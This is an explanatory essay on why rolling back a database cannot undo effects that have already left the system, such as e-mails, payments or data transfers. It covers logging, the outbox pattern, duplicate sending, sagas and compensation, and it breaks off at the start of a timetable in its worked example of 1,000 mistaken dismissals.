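# External effects that a software rollback cannot undo

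## What can a rollback restore, and what lies beyond its reach?

A rollback returns a computer system's records to an earlier state. Database systems use it so that a power cut or program fault does not leave accounts half changed, and administrators use it to remove errors noticed later. A rollback changes only the system's own records, so it cannot recall an e-mail that an applicant has read, a payment that a bank has credited or a file that another authority has copied into its own system. An external effect is a change or disclosure that reaches a person, organisation or machine outside the system, and its release is the moment the system hands it over.

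Public authorities often run into this limit, because they record decisions in databases but carry them out through letters, payments and data transfers. A benefits office that stops a claim by mistake can restore the database row, but the claimant still has the letter saying the claim was stopped, and may already have borrowed money because of it.

### Transactions, logs and checkpoints

A transaction is a group of changes that a system makes completely or not at all. For example, if a program transfers 100 euros between two accounts, a failure must not leave only one of them changed. A transaction either commits, which makes its internal changes permanent, or aborts, in which case the system restores every value the transaction had altered. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), the computer scientist Jim Gray traced the idea to contract law, where the parties negotiate until they sign a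 binding contract and can then adjust a bad deal only through another deal or the courts. Gray applied the same principle to computers, so if a committed transaction underpaid someone, another transaction must pay the difference. A later action that offsets an earlier one in this way is called a compensation.

To restore old values, the system must have kept them, which it does in a log, a file it only ever appends to. LibreTexts' *All-Or-Nothing Atomicity II*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, describes the procedure. Before a program overwrites a value, it appends a log record containing the transaction's identity, an instruction that would install the new value and an instruction that would restore the old one. The record has to come first because overwriting destroys the old value. If the system crashed after an unlogged overwrite, there would be no systematic way to find the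 change and reverse it. When the transaction succeeds, the system appends a record of that outcome, and the transaction commits at the moment that record is entered.

Suppose the power fails after the program has debited the 100 euros but before it has credited them. On restart, a recovery procedure reads the log backwards, finds the debit from the unfinished transaction and runs the instruction that restores the old balance. If the log already contains the commit, the procedure works forwards and applies the missing credit. If the power fails again during recovery, the procedure can start over and reach the same result. The system periodically writes a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of its state or a list of the transactions in progress, so that recovery can begin there instead of reading the whole log.

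An operator can therefore use the log to roll back a single unfinished transaction, or restore a saved copy of an entire database long after thousands of transactions have committed. Neither operation can undo effects outside the database. Gray compared the log to the string that Theseus unrolled in the Labyrinth and followed back to the entrance. The string let Theseus retrace his path but did not bring the Minotaur back to life.

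### Actions that a log cannot reverse

Gray sorted actions by what an abort requires of them. An unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file, needs neither undoing nor redoing. A protected action, such as an ordinary database update, is one the system can and must undo or redo. A real action, such as operating a cash dispenser or an airplane's wings, cannot be undone once it has happened. Gray also counted the commit itself as real, since only further transactions can alter the result afterward. A slide from the University of Washington's *Atomicity* lecture similarly lists transferring money, printing a ticket and firing a missile as operations that cannot be undone.

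Sending an e-mail changes category in this scheme as the message travels. While the message waits in an agency's own queue, the agency can delete it, so sending it is a protected action in Gray's sense. A few seconds later, when the message is on the recipient's server, sending it has become a real action. The designer has some control over when that happens. Gray's rule was to defer every real action until the transaction commits. The system first writes the intended action to the log, with a sequence number so that a restart does not, for example, dispense the same cash twice. The outbox, a table of effects still to be sent, applies the same principle.

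LibreTexts' *All-Or-Nothing Atomicity I* describes the discipline this rule requires of programmers. Before the commit, the program must be able to back out without leaving a trace, so it may not print a check. After the commit, it must run to the end whatever happens, so it should already have secured everything it needs. A designer could in principle provide a second message, "Please ignore my previous communication!", as the undo instruction for a first, though LibreTexts notes that designers would not normally do this. Systems that do act before the commit need a similar remedy, such as a letter asking for the check back, but the recipient can refuse or may have spent the money.

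### The output commit problem

Researchers in fault tolerance met the same obstacle in networks of programs that exchange messages. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, describes what happens when a program sends a message, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint it saved before sending. Its restored state has no record of sending the message, but the recipient's state still shows that the message arrived. No correct run could produce that combination, so the recipient has to roll back as well, and then so does any program that depends on a message the recipient has since sent. In the worst case the whole network returns to its starting point, which the survey calls the domino effect. This is wasteful, but it restores consistency because every participant can roll back.

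A rollback cannot erase a character that a printer has printed or recover cash that a teller machine has paid out. Suppose a machine dispenses 200 euros, and the bank's computer then crashes and restarts from a checkpoint from before the withdrawal. The account shows the 200 euros again, but the customer still has the banknotes, and further rollback cannot correct the mismatch.

This is the output commit problem. Before sending output, the system must ensure it can recover the state that produced it, whatever fails later. It can either save a checkpoint before each output or log every unpredictable event, such as an incoming message, so that it can replay its run to the same point after a crash. The output may have to wait for the checkpoint or log to be saved, and Elnozahy and colleagues use this delay as one of the criteria for comparing designs. The wait is long when all the programs must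 first save a joint checkpoint. Input needs similar care because people outside the system may not be able to supply it again. A common approach is to store each incoming message before the program processes it.

The guarantee is only that the system can return to the state from which it sent the output. That state may have been wrong.

### A crash and a mistake

Classical recovery theory mostly addresses crashes, which interrupt correct decisions, rather than mistakes, which are wrong decisions that the system carries out perfectly. Elnozahy and colleagues assume that programs fail by stopping, and their survey excludes other kinds of failure. According to introductory slides from the University of Washington, recovery aims to produce a database that contains exactly the updates of committed transactions.

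If a clerk enters the wrong amount and the server crashes a second after the transaction commits, recovery restores the wrong amount. Liu and Hao, who study malicious transactions, note that traditional recovery never undoes a committed transaction, even though a commit does not guarantee that the transaction's effects are desirable.

Gray expected that even with perfect hardware and software, at least one transaction in 100 would fail because of a data-entry or authorization error. Those are the errors that a person or a check catches in time; transactions with uncaught errors commit. Lomet, Vagena and Barga (2006), in *Recovery from “Bad” User Transactions*, observe that no system mechanism prevents a user from crediting the wrong amount or charging for an item that nobody shipped. Similarly, a personnel database can verify that an employee exists and that a dismissal date is a valid date,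 but not whether the employee should be dismissed.

Once a bad transaction has committed, the standard remedy is point-in-time recovery. The operator loads a backup, uses the log to roll it forward and stops just before that transaction. This removes the mistake, but also every transaction that committed after it. Lomet and colleagues estimate that on a busy system this can mean hundreds or even thousands of transactions. Staff must then submit them again, often by hand, and some will produce different results the second time.

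Lomet and colleagues built a more selective method into Microsoft's SQL Server. It logs what each transaction reads as well as what it writes, so that software can trace which later transactions used bad data. In their example, transaction 1 is bad, transaction 3 read a value that 1 had written, 5 read a value from 3, and 6 read a value from 5. The software undoes those four and keeps transactions 2 and 4. Someone still has to discover that transaction 1 was bad, and Lomet and colleagues expect this step to be manual in most cases. *Rewriting histories*, a paper on malicious transactions, also develops a way to back out the bad ones. It describes the existing choices as a complete rollback, which destroys good work too, or compensation, whose usefulness depends on the application.

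These methods repair the database. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) also deals with what people outside the system have already seen. It cites earlier studies that attribute roughly 20% to 50% of system outages to operator error, and it describes an e-mail store that an operator can rewind, repair and replay without losing mail that arrived in the meantime. During the replay, the software compares what users originally saw with what the repaired system would now show them. It cannot undo what a user has already read, so when a message has changed or vanished, it usually places a note in the mailbox to explain the discrepancy and apologise.

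### Where the system boundary runs

The system boundary is the line around everything whose earlier state the operator can restore without anyone else's help. To find it, one needs a test for exact restoration. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, supply one in a preprint of November 2026. They wrote it for AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, but nothing in the test depends on the operator being a machine. It has three conditions:

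1. A version history or a copy made beforehand records the earlier state in full.
2. The operator already has the power to write that state back, without another person's intervention.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

They point out that an audit log can meet the recording condition without meeting the other two. For example, an agency may know exactly what a citizen's bank balance was yesterday but have no way to restore it.

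This is a strict definition, not an experimental finding. A wrong name on a public web page fails the test as soon as one visitor has seen it, and the operator may never learn whether anyone did. Waghmare and Sufi relax the definition for changes that trigger an incidental notification, which their scheme rates by whether the operator can reverse the change itself. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts the notification may give a higher rating. The stricter reading seems better for a public authority. An automatic message that an employee's account has closed can alarm her as much as a formal letter, so it should count as an external effect.

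Restoring something that passes the test is not always wise. An operator who restores an old copy of a file may erase what a colleague has since added to it. Point-in-time recovery has the same defect on a larger scale.

### An invented example: 1,000 dismissals

An agency runs an automated job that selects 1,000 employees for dismissal, 400 of them wrongly. The job marks their personnel records, closes their accounts, emails notices to their private addresses, releases their final pay to a bank, and sends the list of names to another agency.

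The job runs without crashing, commits its decision before any effect leaves the system, and keeps a complete log. It therefore follows Gray's rule and meets the requirement of the output commit problem, but four hundred people still receive a dismissal notice in error. If the power had failed after the 300th notice, a well-built recovery procedure would have resumed the job and delivered the other 700.

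Suppose the agency discovers the error the next day and restores its database from a copy that it made just before the job ran.

| Step | What the restored database reverses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the personnel records | All 1,000 marks, including the 600 correct ones | Staff must re-enter every other change made since the copy |
| Closing the accounts | The closures, if the agency runs the account system itself and the copy includes it | A day without access; closures at any outside provider |
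| E-mailing the notices | Only the agency's own entry that it sent them | 1,000 notices in private mailboxes |
| Releasing final pay | Only the entry in the agency's ledger | The money, at the bank or already with the employees |
| Sending the list | Only the agency's record of the transfer | The other agency's copy, and anything it has done on the strength of it |

The restoration makes matters worse in one respect for the notices, the pay and the list, because it removes all trace of these effects from the agency's records even though they have happened. Elnozahy and colleagues describe the same mismatch, in which one system's state shows that a message was received but the other's doesn't show that it was sent. Here, though, the bank and the employees will not roll back to match. If the agency corrects its selection and runs the job again, it may pay the 600 a second time. Unless it kept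 a copy of the log elsewhere, it has also deleted its list of the people to whom it owes a correction.

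## How does an outbox keep an effect inside until the decision is recorded?

Gray's rule of deferring every real action until the commit is hard to follow when a program stores its decisions in a database but sends its messages through another system, such as a mail server, because no single transaction covers both. An outbox solves this by storing the message in the database in the same transaction as the decision. A separate process, the relay, sends the message after the transaction commits.

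### The dual-write problem

*Transactional outbox pattern*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, uses "dual write" for an operation that writes to two different systems. For example, a benefits office's program might stop a claim in the database and e-mail the claimant. It can do either step first, and the error caused by a failure between them depends on the order.

If the program commits the decision but crashes before sending the e-mail, the payments stop and the claimant does not learn why. The period for an appeal may run out before she asks. Restarting the program does not send the e-mail, because the database has no record that it was still unsent.

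If the program sends the e-mail first, the database may reject the change or crash before committing it. The payments then continue, but the claimant has received notice that they have ended. In AWS's example, an airline booking rolls back after the notification has gone out, and the payment service takes the money anyway.

Sending the message inside the transaction does not help either, because the transaction may not commit (Richardson, 2025, *Pattern: Transactional outbox*). Another common approach is to have the database library trigger the message as soon as the commit succeeds. Decodable (2024), a data-streaming company, warns against this in a review of the outbox pattern, because the process can crash after the commit but before the message is sent.

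### System R's missing message recovery

Database researchers ran into this problem early, with System R, an experimental database that IBM's San Jose laboratory designed in 1974 and 1975. Gray, McJones and colleagues later evaluated its recovery system in *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager*, which has a part headed "Message Recovery, an Oversight". They wrote that they had not appreciated in the initial design that a transaction's database changes and output messages must either all take effect or all be undone. Programs sent their messages through the operating system's ordinary terminal interface, which had no recovery.

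The sample program in the System R paper moves money between two accounts, sends the message "TRANSFER DONE" and then commits. If System R had crashed after sending the message but before committing, the restart would have undone the transfer after the clerk had seen the confirmation.

Gray and colleagues called the omission "a major design error". They proposed that the system log output messages and that the component that handles commits coordinate their delivery. They said commercial systems already did this correctly. Programmers now have to build this themselves whenever the database and the mail server are separate products.

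### From decision to sent message

The outbox is an ordinary database table. The layout below, for the benefits office, simplifies one that Decodable describes and adds a status column.

| Column | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| id | 8f21 | Identifies the message, even if the relay sends it twice |
| claim | 4711 | Links the message to the record it concerns |
| type | claim stopped | Determines where the relay sends the message |
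| content | "Your claim ends on 31 May." | The text of the notice |
| status | pending | Shows whether the relay has sent the message |

The process has five steps:

1. The program opens a transaction, changes claim 4711 to "stopped" and inserts the row into the outbox.
2. The program commits, and both changes become permanent together. If the transaction aborts, both disappear.
3. The relay reads the outbox. It sees only rows from committed transactions, so it cannot pick up a message about a decision that may yet fail.
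4. The relay sends the e-mail.
5. The relay changes the row's status to "sent", or deletes the row.

According to Richardson, this guarantees that a message goes out if and only if the transaction commits. The database ensures that no message goes out without a commit, but sending the message after a commit depends on the relay, and the mail server may be down for hours. Protean's *Outbox Pattern*, the documentation of a programming framework, describes a relay that retries after 60 seconds, then 120, then 240, and eventually marks the row "abandoned". If nobody checks the abandoned rows, the claimant is no better informed than she would have been without an outbox, although the office has a record of the failure.

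The guarantee also requires the outbox and the decision to be in the same database. Protean keeps a history of events in one store and the outbox in another, and no transaction spans both. It therefore writes the history first, and after a crash it uses the history to recreate missing outbox rows where it can. Richardson notes that a developer might also defeat the scheme by forgetting to write the message, since the database will accept a stopped claim without a notice.

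Particular Software, which sells a ready-made outbox, warns in *Transactions* that small mistakes in a home-made one can lose messages. The sample relay in AWS's guide contains such a mistake. It sends a batch of messages to a queue and then deletes all their rows without checking whether the queue accepted each message, although the queue can accept some and reject others.

In most descriptions of the pattern, the relay hands the message to a broker, a program that passes messages between other programs. If the agency runs the broker, the message stays inside the system boundary until a mail program passes it to an outside server. A status of "sent" in the outbox may therefore mean only that the message has reached the next queue.

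### Polling the table or reading the log

A relay can find new messages by polling, which means querying the outbox at regular intervals. Richardson's *Pattern: Polling publisher* lists the advantage of polling as working with any SQL database. Querying more often sends messages sooner but puts more load on the database.

Polling can also skip a message. Suppose two clerks stop two different claims at nearly the same time. The first clerk's transaction takes number 7 for its outbox row and the second clerk's takes number 8, but number 8 commits first. A relay that records the highest number it has sent will send number 8 and then look only for numbers above 8. When number 7 commits, the relay misses it. One solution is for the relay to wait to send a row until every older transaction has finished.

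AWS's sample relay does not have this gap, because it keeps no bookmark and fetches whatever rows are left. It would still send number 8 before number 7. AWS maintains that timestamps and sequence numbers preserve the order of messages, but Decodable disputes this for transactions that run at the same time, and the example supports Decodable. Sending notices about unrelated claims out of order is less serious than skipping one, because their order rarely matters and a skipped notice always does.

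The alternative is for the relay to read the database's own log, which already records every change for recovery. The relay then finds the outbox rows in the exact order their transactions committed. Decodable recommends this method and says the delay between the Postgres database and the broker is usually tens of milliseconds. The disadvantage is that each database has its own log format, so the relay needs what *Pattern: Transaction log tailing* calls "database specific solutions".

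Since the log keeps a copy, a program can insert the outbox row and delete it within the same transaction, which stops the table from growing. Postgres can also write the message only to the log. This is efficient, but it leaves staff without a table where they can look up or cancel a pending notice. A public authority may therefore prefer a slower relay and a table that people can read.

### Why the same notice can go out twice

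A crash can interrupt the process at four points:

| When the crash happens | What the database contains afterwards | What the relay does on restart |
|---|---|---|
| Before the commit | An active claim and no outbox row | Nothing |
| After the commit, before sending | A stopped claim and a pending row | Sends the notice |
| After sending, before marking | A stopped claim and a pending row | Sends the notice again |
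| After marking | A stopped claim and a row marked "sent" | Nothing |

The two middle rows leave the database in the same state, so the relay cannot determine from the database whether the notice has gone out. If it sends the notice, it may produce a duplicate. Marking the outbox row before sending would prevent duplicates, but a crash between the two steps would lose the notice permanently. Designers normally accept the duplicates and call the result at-least-once delivery.

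Running several relays at once can also create duplicates, because two of them may read the same pending row. In Protean's design, a relay must first claim the row by writing its name and an expiry time into it, and the database lets only one relay succeed. The claim expires after five minutes by default, so another relay can take over if the first one crashes. If the first relay crashed after sending the notice, the second one sends it again.

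*TransMail*, an incident report from the software company Zoho, describes how a memory problem prevented a server from saving updates. The system sent e-mails but could not mark them as processed, so it kept retrying. About 1.6 million duplicates entered the outgoing queue. Zoho blocked about 1.5 million of them, but around 100,000 reached recipients. The block also removed some ordinary e-mails, so some users may have missed notifications.

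### Idempotency keys and human readers

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a receiver recognise and ignore a repeated request. The relay can attach the outbox row's id to every attempt as the key. The receiver stores the ids it has processed and discards any request whose id it has already stored. *Pattern: Idempotent Consumer* gives the example of a program that subtracts a debit from an account balance, where processing the same message twice would make the balance wrong.

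Some requests are harmless to repeat even without a key. Particular Software contrasts turning on the lights, which has the same result however often you do it, with flipping the light switch. Similarly, a receiver can safely process "set claim 4711 to stopped" twice, but not "pay 300 euros".

A key works only as long as the receiver stores it. If a bank deletes its list of keys after a day and the relay repeats a payment request after two days, the bank pays again. Decodable suggests numbering messages with a value that always increases, such as their position in the database log. The receiver then needs to store only the highest number it has processed and can discard any message numbered at or below it.

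The sender also has to use the same key for every attempt at the same effect. If a program generates a new key for each attempt, or if staff rerun a whole job, the repeats can look like new requests to the receiver. Particular Software notes that comparing message ids does not catch two messages with the same content but different ids. For payments, a key built from the decision is therefore safer, for example one that combines the claim number and the month of the benefit.

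Idempotency keys do not work when the receiver is a person reading e-mail. Her mail server will normally deliver both copies, and she cannot discard the second before seeing it. She could compare reference numbers, if the notice has one, but she may wonder whether the office has stopped another of her benefits. The office can use an e-mail provider that accepts idempotency keys and drops a repeated request before it becomes a second message, although this does not prevent duplicates that arise inside the provider's own systems.

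If no key is available, the office has to decide whether a duplicate or an omission is worse. For a notice that starts an appeal period, a duplicate does less harm than a missing letter. For a payment, it may be better to stop and have someone check with the bank.

### Why a joint commit rarely helps

Two-phase commit is a protocol that makes several systems commit together. A coordinator first sends each system a request to prepare, which means saving its changes in a form it can still complete or undo. If every system confirms that it is prepared, the coordinator instructs them all to commit. Otherwise they all abort. In theory this removes the dual-write problem, because the database and the message system would either both commit or both abort.

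Every participant in two-phase commit must support the protocol, and Particular Software reports that managed cloud services do not support the coordinator that Windows uses for it. According to Decodable, the office could then record a decision only while both its database and its message system were running, whereas an outbox needs only the database. A prepared system must also keep the affected records locked until it receives the coordinator's decision. While Gray and colleagues were debugging the two-phase commit they had added to System R, several transactions stayed in doubt for two weeks and through tens of restarts.

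Outside parties make this even harder. A bank is unlikely to let a benefits office lock its accounts indefinitely, and a claimant's mailbox has no prepared state in which a message has arrived but she cannot yet read it.

### Repeated sending after a restored backup

A restored backup can cause duplicates even if nothing has crashed and the relay has worked perfectly. Suppose that the benefits office sends its notices in batches, and that an operator later has to restore the database:

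| Time | Event | Status of the outbox row |
|---|---|---|
| 11:50 | The program stops claim 4711 and commits | Pending |
| 12:00 | The office makes a backup | Pending, also in the backup |
| 13:00 | The relay e-mails the notice | Sent |
| 14:00 | An operator restores the noon backup to repair an unrelated fault | Pending |
| 14:05 | The relay starts again and e-mails the notice a second time | Sent |

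The number of duplicates depends on how many rows were pending when the office made the backup. There may be only a few with a fast relay, or thousands after a large batch job or a mail outage.

Restoring the noon backup loses any decision made after noon. *Microservice Disaster Crash Recovery* (Manouvrier, Pautasso and Rukoz, 2020) calls the period after the last backup the "amnesia interval". If a clerk stopped another claim at 12:30 and the notice left at 13:00, the restored database contains neither the decision nor its outbox row. When the clerk enters the decision again, the program creates a row with a new id, and the claimant gets a second notice, which no key would catch because the id is different.

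Rising numbers can also cause a receiver to discard new messages. After the restoration, the database log continues from its noon position and reuses numbers that the receiver has already seen. A receiver that discards everything at or below the highest number it has seen would then ignore new messages until the log passed its old position.

Pardon, Pautasso and Zimmermann analyse the same kind of mismatch in *Consistent Disaster Recovery for Microservices*, for cooperating programs that each have their own database. If one program returns to an old backup and the others do not, bringing it up to date can create duplicate entries in the others' records, with unwanted side effects. They argue that a consistent backup of the whole group is possible only if all the programs stop accepting changes while it runs. An agency can pause its own systems, but it cannot pause a bank's systems or its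 claimants' mailboxes.

Well-documented cases of repeated sending after a restoration are hard to find. In *Old sent emails being resent for no apparent reason*, a support thread at a web-hosting company, a customer complains that e-mails from months or years earlier are going out again. The reply mentions a restored site backup as one possible cause, but nobody in the thread confirms it. The way an outbox works implies that a restoration can cause repeated sending, but how often this happens is unknown.

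### Safeguards for a restoration

The simplest precaution is to keep the relay switched off until someone has checked the outbox. The forum software Discourse similarly suspends outgoing e-mail whenever an administrator restores a backup, and displays a reminder to switch it back on, according to *Disabling email on backup restore*, a thread on its support forum. Users in the thread asked for an "isolation mode" that would also stop Discourse from automatically calling other websites and deleting incoming mail on an outside server. Discourse had no such mode, so one of them published an add-on.

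Business software has comparable switches, and administrators need to know what each one covers. Dynamics Communities' *How to Enable Administration Mode in Power Platform* explains that Microsoft's business platform automatically puts a restored environment into administration mode. That mode alone only keeps ordinary users out. Microsoft lists a separate, optional setting that disables background operations, including e-mail, but warns that custom code continues to run even then. That code could still contact an outside service.

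The business software Odoo has a "neutralize" option that deactivates mail servers, payment providers and delivery carriers when an administrator restores a database, according to a consultant on Odoo's forum. The option is meant for test copies, so an office that used it to restore its live system would have to turn each connection back on.

Switching off the relay gives staff time, but they still need to find out which messages have already left. The office therefore needs a send log outside the database it restores. Protean keeps sent rows for a while as an audit trail, but they are in the same database, so a restore would reset them too.

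Writing to a separate log is itself a dual write, so the relay should make two entries for each message, "about to send" beforehand and "sent" afterwards. After a restoration, staff or a program can compare every pending row with the log:

- If the log contains "sent", the row needs only a corrected status.
- If the log contains no entry, the relay can send the message.
- If the log contains only "about to send", someone has to look at the mail server's records or ask the bank.

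The log should include the claim number and decision type as well as the message id, so that staff can also recognise a notice about a decision that the restoration has erased.

An expiry time on each message limits the damage if these checks fail. In November 2019, phones across the United States received text messages from the previous Valentine's Day. Inquirer Technology's *Got a weird text?* (2019) reported that a server at the telecommunications company Syniverse had failed on 14 February and sent its stored messages when it came back into service. These messages were late rather than duplicated, but the queue was as out of date as a restored outbox. Digital Trends put the number of messages at 168,000 and reported that Syniverse normally keeps undelivered texts for only 24 to 72 hours, a limit that the failure had bypassed. The expiry time should therefore be part of the message, and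 the relay should check it immediately before sending. A person then needs to look at any expired notice, since the claimant may still have a right to receive it.

### Correct delivery of a wrong decision

An ordinary outbox prevents messages about decisions that never took effect, but if a wrong decision is committed, the relay still sends the message about it moments later.

Engineers try to keep that interval as short as possible. arc42, a documentation project for software architects, recommends measuring the age of the oldest unsent row and raising an alarm when it exceeds a set limit. It also describes a test in which engineers repeatedly stop a program after the commit but before it sends the message. Over 1,000 runs, the outbox should lose no messages and send none about changes that did not happen.

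The agency in the earlier example could pass this test and still send 400 people a dismissal notice by mistake. An operator could discard the mistaken rows while they were pending, but a relay that takes milliseconds would leave no time to notice the error unless the agency deliberately delayed the release.

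## Where in a chain of automated steps is the point of no return?

Discarding the mistaken notices from the outbox might not spare the 400 employees, depending on what the dismissal job had already done. A long process changes many records, often in several systems, and each change commits at a different time. The point of no return is the step in that process after which nobody can fully restore the earlier situation.

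### Sagas

A transaction normally keeps other programs away from the records it is changing until it commits. This works for a transfer that takes a fraction of a second, but a process that runs for hours would hold up other programs for too long. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a process into a sequence of short transactions, called a saga. Each step commits on its own, and other programs can work on the same records between steps. The designer also supplies a compensation for each step. The database system guarantees that either every step completes or the compensations make up for the ones that did.

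Suppose a benefits office moves a claimant from one benefit to another, and a rule forbids anyone to receive both:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | End the old benefit | Reinstate the old benefit |
| 2 | Open the new benefit | Close the new benefit |
| 3 | Reserve money for it in this year's budget | Cancel the reservation |

If the budget is exhausted, step 3 aborts and an ordinary rollback removes any changes it made. Steps 1 and 2 have already committed, so the system compensates for them by closing the new benefit and then reinstating the old one. It works in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If it reinstated the old benefit first, the claimant would briefly have both.

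The disadvantage is that other programs can see the unfinished work. Between steps 1 and 2 the claimant has no benefit, and a program that lists current claimants at that moment will leave her out.

### What a compensation restores

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) shows that the effect of a compensating transaction depends on whether other transactions have read the changed values. If none have, it simply undoes the change. If some have, it leaves their work in place and brings the database to a consistent state, which may differ from the state the database would have reached without the original transaction.

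Their example is a flight with 100 seats, 95 of them already reserved. The airline's database also counts the requests it has rejected, which stand at 10. One customer reserves five seats, a second asks for three, and the first then cancels:

| Event | Seats reserved | Requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 10 |
| First customer reserves five seats | 100 | 10 |
| Second customer asks for three seats | 100 | 11 |
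| First customer cancels | 95 | 11 |
| Result if the first customer had never booked | 98 | 10 |

The cancellation removes exactly the five seats, but the second customer still has no reservation. Korth and colleagues consider this outcome acceptable even though it fails their strictest test, soundness. A compensation is sound if the database ends up as it would have if only the other transactions had run.

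Soundness is easy to achieve when the order of operations makes no difference. If one transaction adds 2 to a total and another adds 7, subtracting the 2 afterwards leaves the correct total. The airline's program, however, checked for free seats and then accepted or rejected the request, and the later subtraction could not change that decision. Similarly, an employee who reads in a letter that she has lost her job may accept another one, and a retraction a week later does not cancel her new contract.

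A related problem arises when another process copies a changed value before compensation restores it. *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems* (Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava, 2001) gives an example in which two values, a and b, must both stay above a third, c. They start at 5, 5 and 4. One process lowers b to 4 and is due to lower c next. Meanwhile, a second process copies b into a. Lowering c then fails, and the compensation restores b to 5, but a is still 4 and no longer above c. The paper's method prevents this by stopping the other processes it coordinates from using the changed value until the first process has either committed to finishing or run its compensation.

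Designing a compensation also involves policy. Korth and colleagues point out that when a customer returns goods, the shop has to choose between a refund and store credit, and decide whether to cancel the replacement stock it ordered and whether to keep the customer on its mailing list. Breitbart, Garcia-Molina and Silberschatz (1992), in *Overview of Multidatabase Transaction Management*, suggest that the compensation for a mistaken deposit that someone has already withdrawn might be a penalty charge or a message to the legal department.

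Korth and colleagues leave out Gray's real actions, such as dispensing money, "for simplicity's sake". Their results therefore apply to changes that other database transactions have read, but not to letters or payments that have left the system, which are a harder case.

### Compensatable, pivot and retriable steps

Some steps have no adequate compensation, so researchers extended the saga to include them. Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues proposed a model in 1990 in which steps with and without a compensation could belong to the same process. Later work distinguished three kinds of step, which Zhang and colleagues define as follows:

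- A compensatable step is one whose effects a further transaction can offset after it has committed.
- A retriable step is certain to succeed if the system repeats it often enough.
- A pivot is neither compensatable nor retriable.

Buying a non-refundable plane ticket is an example of a pivot, because the buyer cannot return the ticket and repeated attempts to buy one may never succeed if the flight is full. A deposit is retriable because a bank account usually has no upper limit, but a withdrawal is not, since the account may not contain enough money.

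A deposit is not always compensatable, however. If the system pays 100 dollars into an account at another bank, the holder may spend it before the system tries to take it back, and the withdrawal can then fail because the account cannot go below zero. An authority that pays the wrong person is in roughly the same position. It can retry a failed payment until it succeeds, but it cannot count on getting the money back.

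Zhang and colleagues credit the division to Mehrotra and colleagues. The primary source is probably *A transaction model for multidatabase systems* by Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992), although its abstract mentions only compensatable and retriable steps. The survey by Breitbart and colleagues from the same year uses "pivot" more broadly, to mean the one step, of any kind, whose commit determines that the whole process will go ahead.

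### The ordering rule

Whichever step fails, the system needs a way to finish. It can go back by running compensations or forward by retrying. The order of the steps follows from this requirement:

1. The pivot may fail, in which case the system has to go back. Every step before the pivot must therefore be compensatable.
2. Once the pivot has committed, the system cannot go back past it. Every step after the pivot must therefore be retriable.
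3. If a process had two pivots and the second failed, the system could neither undo the first nor complete the second. A process can therefore have only one.

Checks belong at the beginning because they change nothing, so a failed check leaves nothing to compensate. A step that is both compensatable and retriable can go on either side of the pivot, but after is usually better because the system will then never have to reverse it.

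A designer can relax the rule by providing alternatives. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel agent's program that withdraws the fare, buys a non-refundable ticket and then rents a car. If the car rental, which comes after the pivot, fails, the program can book a limousine seat instead. A benefits office could similarly post a letter if an e-mail address no longer works.

A retried step may read different values the second time, which causes trouble if another step has already used the earlier values. For example, a dismissal notice might state the employee's final pay. If the payment then fails and the program recalculates the amount when it retries, the employee may receive a different sum from the one in her notice. The program should therefore calculate the amount once, before the pivot, and store it.

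### The case for the first external effect

The ordering rule depends on the designer labeling each step correctly. A designer could label an e-mail compensatable because the system can send a correction, and then place it early in the process. On a stricter view, the point of no return is the first external effect, whatever its label.

The argument for this view starts with the recipient, who cannot unlearn what she has read in a notice. She may also act on it before a correction arrives, by calling a lawyer or telling her family. Any correction then depends on other people. She has to open and believe the second letter, a bank has to return the money, and another authority has to delete its copy of the file.

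The theory of compensation allows a plain undo only while nobody has read the change. A database can log who read a value, but an agency that sends a letter has no record of who has seen it or what they did next, so it cannot list everything a full compensation would have to cover.

### Refunds, deletions and minor effects

Taken literally, the argument is too broad, because an agency can cancel some external effects cleanly. Suppose it reserves a hotel room for a hearing, with free cancellation until Friday. If it cancels on Thursday, it owes nothing and the hotel can rent the room to someone else. The agency still needs the hotel's cooperation, but the hotel promised it in advance. The reservation therefore becomes irreversible on Friday, unless the agency arranges an extension.

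Even a free cancellation can affect a third party. The hotel may have turned another guest away on Wednesday, just as the airline rejected the second customer. The agency can still return to its earlier position, but the cancellation does not undo that guest's loss. How fully a cancellation undoes a booking therefore depends on whose situation one is trying to restore.

Conversely, a step can be irreversible even if nothing has reached anyone outside. If a program deletes the only copy of a personnel file or destroys the only key to an encrypted archive, the agency cannot recover the data. Such a file was by definition never inside the system boundary, which includes only what the operator can restore. But the argument about recipients does not explain why the deletion is irreversible, because the deletion does not inform anybody of anything. The usual remedy is also different, since the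 agency can copy the file before the program deletes it.

External effects also vary greatly in harm, from a duplicate newsletter, which is a nuisance, to a mistaken dismissal notice, which can deprive someone of her livelihood. Even a program that requests the time from an outside server discloses that it is running. If any external effect counted, almost every networked process would pass its point of no return within seconds of starting, and the term would be useless to designers.

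When a job sends notices to many people, each recipient has a separate point of no return. Once the first of 1,000 notices goes out, the agency can no longer spare that employee, but it can still spare the other 999.

For each person or organisation affected, the point of no return is the first step after which the operator cannot restore everything that matters to them using only its own powers and promises that others have already made. In administrative work, this is often the first release of important information to them, or about them to someone else. The point can come earlier if a step deletes something irreversibly, or later if there is a reliable right to cancel.

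This version requires judging what matters to each party, and reasonable people may disagree. An agency should make that judgement before it runs the job, because afterwards it has an incentive to describe the effects as minor. It should also check whether a promise is binding, because a supplier that usually accepts cancellations can still refuse one unless a contract obliges it to accept.

### Tracing the 1,000 dismissals

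In the dismissal example, the job's designer might regard the official notice as the point of no return. The job is due to release the notices at 09:00 on Tuesday, and the designer expects to be able to cancel everything before then. Suppose a reviewer finds the 400 mistakes at 08:00. The agency stops the job, discards the notices, reopens the accounts and removes the marks from the personnel records.

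The timetable below adds details that the earlier description left out:

| Time | Step | What leaves the agency | What remains after the cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
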